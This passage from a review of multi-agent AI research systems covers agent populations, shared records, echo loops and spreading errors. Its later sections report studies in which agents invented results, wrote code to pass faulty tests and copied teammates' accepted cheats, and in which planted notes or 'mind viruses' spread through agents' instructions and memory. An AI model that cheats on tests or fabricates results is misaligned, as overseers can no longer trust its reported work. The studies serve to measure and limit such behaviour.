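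It also rejected the first plan for testing this result. That plan used nine calibration measurements on a regular grid. Ordinary interpolation could have predicted the same four targets from those measurements, so a successful test would not have distinguished the new theory from a much simpler method. The revised plan used ten measurements from which the theory and interpolation made different predictions.

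The first full run met all ten criteria for accuracy but failed two controls. Shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount should have left the signal unchanged, but the signal changed. The experimentalist found that the signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning and had jumped by another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the lights in the room. The principal investigator classified the run as inconclusive. The agents changed the order of the measurements, kept the criteria and ran the experiment again for six hours, and this run passed every check. The measured contrast between the targets was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a count per shot. The theory predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and interpolation predicted zero.

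The verdict on the first run required less judgement than it may seem, because the principal investigator had decided before the experiment that any run with a failed control would count as inconclusive. A single agent following the same rule should have reached the same verdict. The useful part of the protocol may be the requirement that agents set their criteria before they see the results, which a group of any size can adopt. The rejection of the first plan is better evidence for the value of criticism between agents, because it was not based on a numerical threshold.

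Under the protocol, the raw data stayed on the instrument's computer, and the principal investigator judged the experiment from the experimentalist's reports. The principal investigator might not have noticed if the experimentalist had invented results, as some of AgentRxiv's laboratories did.

In MatHarness, one agent carries out the research after the round table, and at set checkpoints an auditor can demand further checks, change the plan or reject a claim. All results, failures and decisions go into a permanent record. The agents keep their current interpretation separately and periodically rebuild it from the record, so that they don't hold on to beliefs the evidence no longer supports.

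The system spent about two weeks studying which atoms gather at the surface of copper–zinc alloys, which industry uses to make methanol. In its draft paper, the system claimed that the shape of a copper surface determines whether formate, a molecule that sticks to the surface, draws zinc to the surface or keeps it away. The auditor pointed out that the two surfaces it had compared also differed in how much formate covered them. New calculations at matching coverage showed the same effect on both surfaces when formate was sparse. On one of them, the effect reversed at higher coverage. The system corrected its explanation before finishing the paper.

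The correction came from the auditor rather than the round table, so the project provides little evidence for the three rules of debate. People also intervened 16 times, mostly to approve decisions. In a small separate test, MatHarness accepted all four sound analyses and caught all four flawed ones. A single model without tools, given one attempt at each analysis, accepted none of the sound ones and caught two of the flawed ones. This is a weak baseline because MatHarness uses tools and works in many steps.

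### The missing comparison

These reports can show that an arrangement is able to carry a project to a tested result, but not that it would beat a single agent or a different arrangement at equal cost. Successful projects are also more likely to become papers than unsuccessful ones, so the published cases are weak evidence of how often a protocol works.

Such comparisons are rare partly because they take so much computing time. Fei and colleagues had already used about 970 hours of graphics-processor time on one project and lacked the resources to repeat it with other agent systems. Researchers could instead replay individual decisions. For example, they could give a single agent the records of the diamond experiment's first run, without the rule about failed controls, and see whether it still calls the result inconclusive. They could do the same with the draft about copper surfaces. Repeating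 these tests many times under several protocols would take far less computing time than repeating the research, but would test only how well agents catch mistakes, not how well they find new ideas.

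## Observations of large populations of research agents

In 2026, several groups of researchers let populations of agents share forums, archives and message systems for days or weeks, and recorded what happened. Unlike the agents on AgentPanel, which mostly exchanged ideas, these agents ran experiments or submitted solutions for checking. The records show how agents behave when nobody assigns their tasks. The records are weaker evidence about the effects of communication, because no group ran a matching population of agents that worked separately on the same tasks with the same computing time.

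Four of these populations communicate in quite different ways. The Station, the environment Du and Chung used, consists of rooms where agents run experiments, publish papers, send private mail, post in public threads or chat live. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public website where anyone can send an agent to work on open problems in mathematics. *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, covers twelve weeks in which 936 agents shared a preprint server and chat rooms. In Research City, which Asaria and colleagues built, agents compete for computing time by writing proposals.

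| | Station | EinsteinArena | Society of AI Scientists | Research City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six agents at a time | Any agent that registers | 936 agents in 35 laboratories | About 10,000 agents, of which a few hundred lead projects |
| Shared channels | Papers, mail, forum, live chat | Leaderboard, best solutions, forum | Preprint server, 229 chat rooms | Library of projects, periodic conferences |
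| Who chooses the work | People set the question and agents choose a direction | Agents choose from a list of problems | People set the topics | A person announces a call and agents propose projects |
| What marks acceptance | An AI reviewer admits papers to the archive | A program checks the score | Agents review one another's studies | Three AI judges score proposals before the work begins |

The Station is by far the smallest, but most of its first agents leave before a run ends. In the October study, a run lasted 300 steps and an ordinary agent could stay for at most 150. A successor running on the same model can take over a departing agent's name and private notes. Every new agent spends its first 20 steps without access to the archive or messages from others, so it can form its own ideas first.

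### Two routes to the same record

In August 2026, Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, reported what agents in the Station did with 12 problems from the catalogue of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions by rewriting programs. Nobody coordinated the agents or prescribed their steps. They obtained new results on five problems:

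- a new infinite family of finite-field Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction of a finite space
- new arrangements of 604 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions
- a record for a discretised version of the Kakeya needle problem, which concerns the space a needle needs to turn around
- a record for the sign uncertainty problem, which concerns functions and their Fourier transforms
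- a much better lower bound for Erdős's minimum-overlap problem.

In one of two further case studies, the agents found new infinite families for Book Ramsey numbers, which come from the mathematics of networks.

Some of this success may be due to the wording of the tasks. 网易's *当AI研究员开始自己“下班摸鱼”，数学界发生了什么* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, explains the difference for Kakeya sets. AlphaEvolve scored constructions for particular prime numbers, and people then turned the patterns into a general formula. The Station's instructions described the primes as only test cases and set the goal of finding a formula for infinitely many of them. The agents recovered the known family and extended it to primes p that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Their sets have (p − 3)/4 fewer points than the classical construction, or 25 fewer for p = 103. AlphaEvolve might have got further with a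 similar instruction.

The minimum-overlap result depended more on the agents' freedom. The researchers had asked for a better upper bound, but the agents proved a better lower bound instead. A manager that assigned tasks might have sent them back to the upper bound. Freedom did not help on every problem, though. 网易 reports that AlphaEvolve's search did better than the Station on problems that need very irregular numerical solutions.

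The sphere problem allows a closer comparison, because agents on EinsteinArena worked on it too. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years, then 592, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Agents on EinsteinArena tried to fit 594. The platform scored each attempt by its total overlap:

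C = Σ max(0, 2 − dᵢⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of outer spheres and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of spheres i and j, measured in radii. Two spheres whose centres are only 1.9 radii apart add 0.1 to the score. A valid arrangement scores exactly zero, so agents could see how close they were.

An agent called CHRONOS first made small improvements to arrangements that were far from valid. Gradient then found a different arrangement with an overlap of 0.156, which several agents refined for a long time with little progress. Next, alpha_omega_agents submitted a new type of arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119. KawaiiCorgi started from this line of solutions, replaced the score with a smoother formula that was easier to optimise, and reduced the loss from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It noticed that most of the products between the spheres' coordinates were very close to whole numbers.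 Rounding them made the arrangement exactly valid.

The open exchange on the platform therefore raised the record by one sphere. Bianchi and colleagues later had agents extend the solution themselves, and this added ten more. One agent found that the valid arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres all shared the same 496 spheres, which led it to an arrangement of 604.

The Station's agents also reached 604. They first proved that the classical type of construction could hold at most 582 spheres. Then they built a core of 496 points and added 54 lines through the centre, each with a point at both ends, which makes 496 + 108 = 604. They found three distinct arrangements, one of them equivalent to EinsteinArena's. Experiments in the Station could usually run for only 15 to 30 minutes, which may have pushed the agents towards proofs rather than long searches.

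Two populations with very different protocols reached the same number within months of each other, so neither protocol was necessary to reach it. The agents may have become good enough to solve this problem in several ways, perhaps even alone.

### Threads beside a leaderboard

EinsteinArena's leaderboard shows only each agent's best solution, and the database discards every submission that doesn't improve on the same agent's earlier ones. An agent could spend a day on a failed method and leave no trace in either. The discussion threads can preserve that work, because agents can use them to post constructions that are promising but not yet valid, explain why they tried a certain family of coordinates, and warn others about numerical errors. In the threads on the sphere problem, 34% of the posts were attempts to find geometric structure in solutions that were otherwise long lists of coordinates.

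On another problem, the second autocorrelation inequality, several agents reported better results with a method that turns the optimisation of a ratio into a series of simpler problems. The record rose from 0.9610 to 0.9626. Part of the gain came from describing the solution with 400,000 intervals, compared with 50,000 in earlier systems.

It's harder to say how much the threads contributed to these records. KawaiiCorgi's decisive step on the sphere problem began from a public solution, which it could have downloaded without reading any posts. Bianchi and colleagues traced which solutions descended from which by measuring how similar they were. Similarity can suggest that an agent built on an earlier solution, but it doesn't show whether the discussion influenced the agent. A better test would give some agents only the leaderboard and solutions, and others the threads as well.

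By May 2026, two months after the launch, agents had set what Bianchi and colleagues count as new records on 11 of the 15 problems. The improvements vary greatly in size. For packing 21 circles in a rectangle, the score rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. On a problem connected with the prime number theorem, it rose from 0.92129 to 0.99490. But the researchers had chosen this problem partly because people already had far better solutions than AI systems did, so it is doubtful whether the result belongs on a list of those that beat all earlier human and AI work.

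The 11 records are also a poor guide to how such a platform would do on other research. The organisers picked problems that a program can check quickly, and the agents chose which of these to try. The platform doesn't ask who operates an agent, so nobody knows how much computing time went into the records or how much the agents' owners helped. The organisers had to repair even these simple checks repeatedly. The check for the sphere problem eventually needed 80-digit arithmetic, because ordinary precision couldn't distinguish valid arrangements from nearly valid ones.

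### Questions without a score

In the October study, Du and Chung tested the Station on questions that no program could score, and counted how many findings of withheld papers the agents rediscovered. They compared the Station with two systems that have a central controller. In Codex Multiagent-v2, a root agent delegates tasks to subagents. AI Scientist-v2 uses a tree search over experiments, and Du and Chung ran it with three different models. All systems had the same total time for experiments.

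| Topic of the withheld paper | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a game-playing network plans ahead | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Simple structure in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How a network with memory represents time | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The supervisor and the pauses for self-assessment don't explain most of these large differences. Without either, the Station still rediscovered 57.9% of the findings on the first topic, three times as many as the best other system. But the Station also combined models from three developers, used an AI reviewer for its papers and had a separate agent write the final report. Nobody has removed the archive, the mail or the forum to see how much each contributes.

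The agents were better at starting an investigation than at deepening it. On the first topic, they could usually find where the network represented its future moves, but they struggled to alter its plans by changing those representations. On the third, the original paper had explained how such networks store and forget information, but the agents often worked on making the network remember more, because that gave them a number to improve. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best.

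The agents' own questions were often weak too. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 agent proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or a 2 out of 5. The author thought the proposals focused on minor details. The self-assessment prompts list similar habits that had taken up agents' time, such as proving at length that an unpromising method fails, building ever more auditing tools, or making small changes to the current best method. Sometimes a prompt helped. One agent had been studying how the game-playing network keeps track of walls, which never move. After a self-assessment, it applied the same analysis to the boxes the network has to push, which bear directly on the network's plans.

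In a further run, the agents studied how a model can pass on a preference, such as a liking for cats, through training data made up only of numbers. They found that the preference transfers best when the added part of the student model is neither very small nor very large. Human researchers reported the same pattern in a paper published after the models' knowledge cutoff. The agents also restored a failed transfer by training only the student's early layers, a result that appears to be new. People searched the output of this single run for interesting findings, so it shows that agents can make such discoveries but not how often they do.

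### Rigour and novelty among 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists* describes a much larger population, whose agents had a similar weakness. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account of the preprint in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. The project grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People supplied hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents, about two thirds of which ran on Claude models, wrote 936 studies and exchanged around 9,500 messages. Most of the studies involved training or examining small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

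Two Gemini models compared 202 of these studies with human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for not claiming more than the evidence supported. They scored 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance.

The gap in novelty looks much wider in the preprint's second comparison, between 125 of the agents' studies and 166 human papers from major conferences. All of them are about continual learning, the agents' most popular subject, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones.

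| | Agents' studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one | 11% | 76% |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise reports that the agents introduced far fewer new concepts. But the table exaggerates the difference between agents and ordinary researchers, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and nobody had selected the agents' studies that way. The first comparison was fairer because it used unselected preprints, but it relied on AI judges that read only the text. In a separate check, all 21 set-ups of text-only judges failed a simple test with scrambled words, so their novelty scores may be unreliable.

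The agents' overall lead in the first comparison came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. All the laboratories shared the same preprint server and chat, so access to these channels was not enough to produce more rigorous papers. The first laboratory's fixed workflow is the more likely cause, although the laboratory may have differed from the others in other ways. Its results are a counterexample to the finding by Wen and colleagues that prescribed steps made agents do worse. Such steps may be more useful for checking a known claim than for finding a new one.

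Sharing didn't lead to long lines of work either, as chains of studies that cited one another were no deeper than chance would produce. In the preprint's controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leading solution instead of exploring, as Lazer and Friedman's model predicts for groups that share solutions quickly. This can be harmless if the solution is good and agents go on to improve different parts of it, as they did in the digit-recognition task of Park and colleagues. It is riskier when the first scores are noisy or the goal is to find something new. Bianchi and colleagues warn that their own leaderboard may also encourage agents to chase small gains and neglect slower ideas. A platform could keep the threads open and hide the scores for the first few days.

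### Referees that run the code

The agents were more successful at finding errors, particularly in their own work. Before the study came out, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly withdrew or revised claims, 32 times in total and often within hours. The laboratories also gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and agents then cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of all studies reported that the evidence supported their main hypothesis. A rule about what counts as success probably did more to encourage the reporting and use of negative results than any particular communication channel.

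In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text of each submission. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because they treated the corrected papers' admission of the limitation as a fault. At these rates, an objection is almost no evidence of a flaw. If half of all papers were faulty, only 52% of those that drew an objection would be faulty. Objecting to disclosed weaknesses also gives authors a reason to hide them.

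The objections were far more useful when run as code. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that authors had deposited. Only 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion, while 24 of the 120 minor ones did. Text-only referees can therefore suggest what to test, but a journal shouldn't accept or reject a paper based on their comments alone.

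An accident at the journal led to a similar finding. When the referees ran out of credit and stopped, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found that each program did something different from what its paper claimed. One overwrote failed attempts with the right answer. The editor posted a warning, and less than two minutes later another agent checked its own submission, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

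The agents often misinterpreted correct numbers, and code can't settle what a number means. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an experiment that is too small will usually miss a real effect. In another case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Other agents running on the same models are likely to share these habits, so adding more of them as referees won't help much.

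Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes an attempt to reduce shared blind spots on MoltJournal, an experimental preprint server for agents. Software selects reviewers from different model families where possible, and agents earn the right to publish by writing adequate reviews. Mixing model families may help, but the panel of nine judges described earlier was equivalent to only about two independent judges, even though it used different models.

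In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a field of study and told them to make correct, useful progress without stopping. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that they would need months to review it all. Unread work can't guide later research, so a population that produces papers quickly needs a way to decide which ones deserve a careful check.

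### Grants in place of assigned tasks

Research City selects projects before agents carry them out. Its central figures are principal investigators, agents with a lasting identity that belong to laboratories and keep records of their own work. Asaria and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The "mayor", the one person in charge, announces a call with a topic, a budget and a time limit, and chooses which laboratories to invite.
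2. Every principal investigator in those laboratories writes a proposal or explains in writing why the work isn't worth doing.
3. Three AI judges score each proposal separately. One assesses the method, another whether the result would be worth the cost, and the third whether the idea is bold enough.
4. The best proposals receive computing time until the budget runs out.

A principal investigator with a grant then directs about a hundred agents through a fixed series of steps. Research City therefore leaves the choice of projects free but prescribes the workflow within each one. Most of the 10,000 agents carry out these steps.

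The first calls drew about 150 proposals and led to a few tens of projects. They also exposed problems with the procedure. The judge of boldness scored proposals about twelve points lower than the other two judges did on a 100-point scale, either because the proposals were timid or because its instructions made it too harsh. One small call attracted nearly a hundred proposals, since agents can write them with very little effort, so the judges' workload could grow much faster than the number of good ideas.

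The mayor's first aim was to improve the pretraining of language models, the long first stage in which they learn from large amounts of text. The call did not specify a method. The laboratories read the literature and concentrated on growth, which means training a small model and then enlarging it. The mayor wrote later calls in response to their papers, so a person also helped narrow the work.

Growing a large model from a small one may or may not save computing time, depending on whether the small model's training is counted. Suppose training a large model from the start takes 100 units of computing time, training the small model takes 30, and enlarging it and finishing the training takes 60. Growth saves 40% if the small model's training is left out and only 10% if it is included. One of the first laboratories found a small gain but couldn't say which way of counting was right. Another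 showed that the same kind of result could look good or bad depending on the method of counting.

A laboratory uninvolved in this work then proposed to rebuild the whole experiment and include the computation used to train the small model in the total for growth. It found a larger advantage than the first laboratory had. The grown model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17% lower than that of a model trained from scratch with the same total computation. The laboratory estimated that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computation.

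The laboratory trained three models with each method, and the results for ordinary training differed by only about a hundredth of the gap between the methods, so chance in training doesn't explain the gap. A flaw in the laboratory's set-up still could, because all six models shared that set-up. The laboratory's ordinary models performed quite differently from those in the earlier paper because it had rebuilt the training text. Several other laboratories tested the same claim without exchanging messages, and they did not all agree. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question.

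This disagreement is useful evidence because the laboratories worked separately. On a shared forum, the later ones might have copied the first one's set-up or adjusted their analysis to match its result. The separation wasn't complete, though, because all the laboratories ran their programs on the same computing system. In one project, an agent looked through the list of running jobs, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited its results. If nobody had noticed, one experiment could have been counted as two.

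Asaria and colleagues suspect, but have not yet tested, that a central planner would have missed the question of how to count the cost, because it would have had to recognise the problem in advance. They cite a smaller experiment with 16 agents, in which a network with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced more novel and better findings than the same number of independent agents at equal cost. That result favours organised groups over isolated agents, but an unorganised group that can communicate is a harder baseline. Research City could provide that baseline by giving such a group the same calls and computing time.

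## Echo loops and cheating that spreads

Any shared record can make evidence look stronger than it is, as in Research City, where one experiment nearly counted as two. Agents often repeat findings they read, and the repetitions stay on record next to the original. Shared records can also spread cheating. If one agent cheats to pass a test and its code is recorded as accepted, other agents can copy the cheat as easily as a real improvement.

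### One experiment counted five times

Suppose the agents on a forum give a new training method a 20% chance of working, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4. One agent tests it and gets a result that is three times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise to 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. Four other agents read the post and write that the method works, without testing it. The evidence hasn't changed, so the probability should stay at 43%. But a reader who takes the five posts for five independent experiments multiplies the odds by three each time:

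1/4 × 3⁵ = 243/4

These odds of about 61 to 1 equal a probability of about 98%. If the reader then posts that the method is well established, the next reader may count that post as a sixth confirmation.

If all five agents had run independent experiments and got the same result, the probability that it was correct would have been 98%. In many real cases, the results are only partly independent, for instance when agents repeat an experiment with the same code and data. If the five results provided only as much evidence as two independent ones, the probability would be 69%.

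Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence partly independent reports provide and tested how language models weigh them. Two sources each produced three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. When one source's three reports agreed, they provided as much evidence as three independent reports if their errors were uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation was 0.3, 1.3 if it was 0.6, and one if the reports were copies.

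Telling models to count each source once therefore didn't always help. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly, which made their estimates worse when the errors were unrelated. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that case, but it did better when the reports were copies. A forum needs a rule that stops agents from counting repeated posts without making them ignore repeated experiments.

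### Tracing claims to their source

Many models don't notice when several reports rest on the same evidence. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models sets of five web pages about invented subjects. In 100 of these sets, all the pages agreed, but their citations led back to one weak source. In one example, every page gave 1204 as the founding date of the fictional Veramoor, and the original source was an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Seven models presented such claims as established fact in 29% to 96% of cases, and the other five in at most 5%.

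Some of the careful models were reacting to the source's admission rather than to the citations. In a second test, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases when it had a single origin and in 93 of 100 when it had two independent origins. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 53 and 62 cases, respectively. Only three of the twelve models clearly distinguished the two conditions, though several of the others are now quite old.

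Even a correct judgement can get lost in a summary. GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak claims when asked about them directly, but when it answered from its own prose summary, without the pages, it called 76 of them established. Adding its verdict to the summary as a separate label reduced this to 3. Labels help only if they are correct, however. Four inexpensive models made no mistakes with correct labels from a stronger model, but accepted weak claims in 159 of 164 cases where the label was wrong.

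For research agents, this suggests that every entry in a shared record should include the evidence for its claim. In the training method example, each of the five posts would include its experiment number, a link to that experiment's code and raw output, and a label marking it as a new run, a new analysis of old data or a repetition. All five posts would have the same experiment number, so a simple program could count them as one.

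The link to the raw output lets other agents check that the experiment took place, which could have exposed the invented results in AgentRxiv. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording which agent introduced, verified or reused a claim. If an experiment later turns out to be wrong, the group can then find every claim that depended on it.

Such records may also keep claims from changing as agents pass them on. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims through chains of five agents, each of which summarised the previous agent's text. Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted the claims, and no agent received new evidence. At the end of the chain, 63% of the claims still had their original meaning when all five agents used the same model, compared with 31% when each agent used a different one.

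When agents passed on every claim with its source, evidence and status, 97% of claims kept their meaning in the chains with a single model. Part of this gain may come from the form the agents filled in, because copying its claim field is easier than summarising a text. The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters. A claim that keeps its meaning can still be false, and the record only makes it easier to see that nobody has verified it.

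### Errors that spread through a group

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (*From Spark to Fire*, 2026) tested six common frameworks for building groups of agents by planting a single outdated note about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the note, even in groups where some agents were assigned to review the work. Models are trained to trust their instructions, so a mistake in an ordinary post might spread less easily.

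How far the error spread also depended on where it started. In the framework LangGraph, an error that began with the supervising agent reached the whole group, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of it. A lead agent's summary therefore deserves more checking than an ordinary post. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictions back to the author and either checks new claims or marks them as unverified. The filter kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

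Once agents have repeated a false claim, correcting one post does little. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, studied agents that scheduled meetings through a shared message board. Some of them falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. Chidichimo asked other agents again in 220 cases where they had believed this. When they were shown the full conversation, 58% of their answers were false. Deleting the single most influential message reduced this only to 50%, but deleting a selected group of messages, most of them redundant, reduced it to 2%. A group that withdraws a claim therefore needs to find the repetitions too, which is much easier if they all carry the same experiment number.

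Agents may also follow a majority that gives no reasons at all. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, had groups of agents choose between pairs of opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. One agent at a time saw everyone else's current choice and then made its own. With nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed the same curve:

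P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second, h is the model's own leaning, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. If β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 57% of the time. If 45 of 50 agents support the second, an agent chooses the first only 11% of the time. The group can then stay close to this majority for a long time, although every member leans the other way. This could happen for 60% of the pairs with Gemini's values of β and h, and for 30% with ChatGPT's.

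These were mostly questions of opinion, and the agents had no arguments or data to consider. But agents face similar pressure in a forum that shows a vote count next to each claim, or in a debate where they see that most of their peers disagree.

A correct majority doesn't guarantee a correct outcome either. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, ran networks of 32 agents that judged whether claims were true. Even when 75% of the agents started with the right answer, it won in only 28% to 45% of runs. The wording of a claim biased agents towards one answer before they read any messages, and this bias outweighed the influence of the majority. The model was small, and a version with 70 billion parameters showed no sign of this bias towards what a claim asserted.

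Adding a judge may not help if the judge reads the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), five agents read a misleading feed and reported their verdicts. The group's answer then came from either a majority vote or a judge model that read the feed and all five reports. Acceptance of the rumour stayed between 59.6% and 75.0%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are more likely to adopt another system's mistake if it matches a wrong answer they already consider plausible. Copies of one model are therefore poorly suited to stopping one another's errors.

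### Copying an accepted cheat

Reward hacking can spread through the same records. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents from bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or stop and report the problem. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

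Vaid found that 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% is due to both the cheat and a sentence telling teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With this sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated (44%). Without the sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. In an experiment that varied the number of cheats in the record, 44% of agents cheated when there were none and 96% when there was one. The table compares results from several experiments with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

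| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat without a label and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |

Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, since agents often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning and copied the same code less when its label changed. The cheat also provides a method that works, which would explain why most agents copied it even when the record labelled it rejected. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

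This creates a problem for records that keep every failed attempt so that agents don't repeat it, because other agents can still use a rejected cheat. A record could describe the rejected submission and hide its code, but Vaid hasn't tested whether removing cheats stops the copying.

Warnings worked best before the cheat had been accepted, and their effect depended on where they appeared. A warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that copied an unlabelled cheat from 54 of 84 to 18. A note next to an honest agent's code in the record had almost no effect on copying an accepted cheat. In another experiment with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

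Instructions may be a better place for a warning, because agents read them first. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) designed ideas that spread from agent to agent through messages and memory files. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. These ideas were beliefs and goals rather than ways to pass a test, so the result may not carry over to cheating.

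To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12%. But on the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the problem.

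Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem whose record was empty. When the same conversation continued into the new problem, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Replacing agents, which helped stalled teams in the experiments by Tan and colleagues, may therefore also limit cheating.

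### Differences between models and tasks

In all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in the record, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat. All the OpenAI models and both open models that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the opposite order. They trained small models that learned to cheat on programming tests, then showed the small models' code to other models as examples. With ten examples from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. But GPT-5.5 cheated in about a quarter of the cases where it had failed a task and could try again after seeing the test results. The two studies used different versions of the models and different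 kinds of cheat, so neither shows that one developer's models are safe in general.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows as agents learn from one another's accepted code. Suppose each agent reads k accepted submissions, cheats with probability θ if one of them is a cheat, and solves the task honestly with probability u if none is. While cheats are rare, their share of accepted submissions changes at each step by a factor of

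R = kθ/u

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the share falls if agents solve 80% of tasks honestly (R = 0.625) and more than doubles if they solve only 20% (R = 2.5). Honest solutions dilute the cheats, so cheating is most likely to spread on problems that agents can rarely solve, which include many research problems.

Vaid's tasks are the extreme case, because all were programming problems with one faulty test that no honest program could pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates would probably be lower on tasks where honest work can succeed.

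Review can reduce the spread of cheating. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the test, so a reviewer should judge the code before it sees the score.

### A hundred agents and a flawed proof checker

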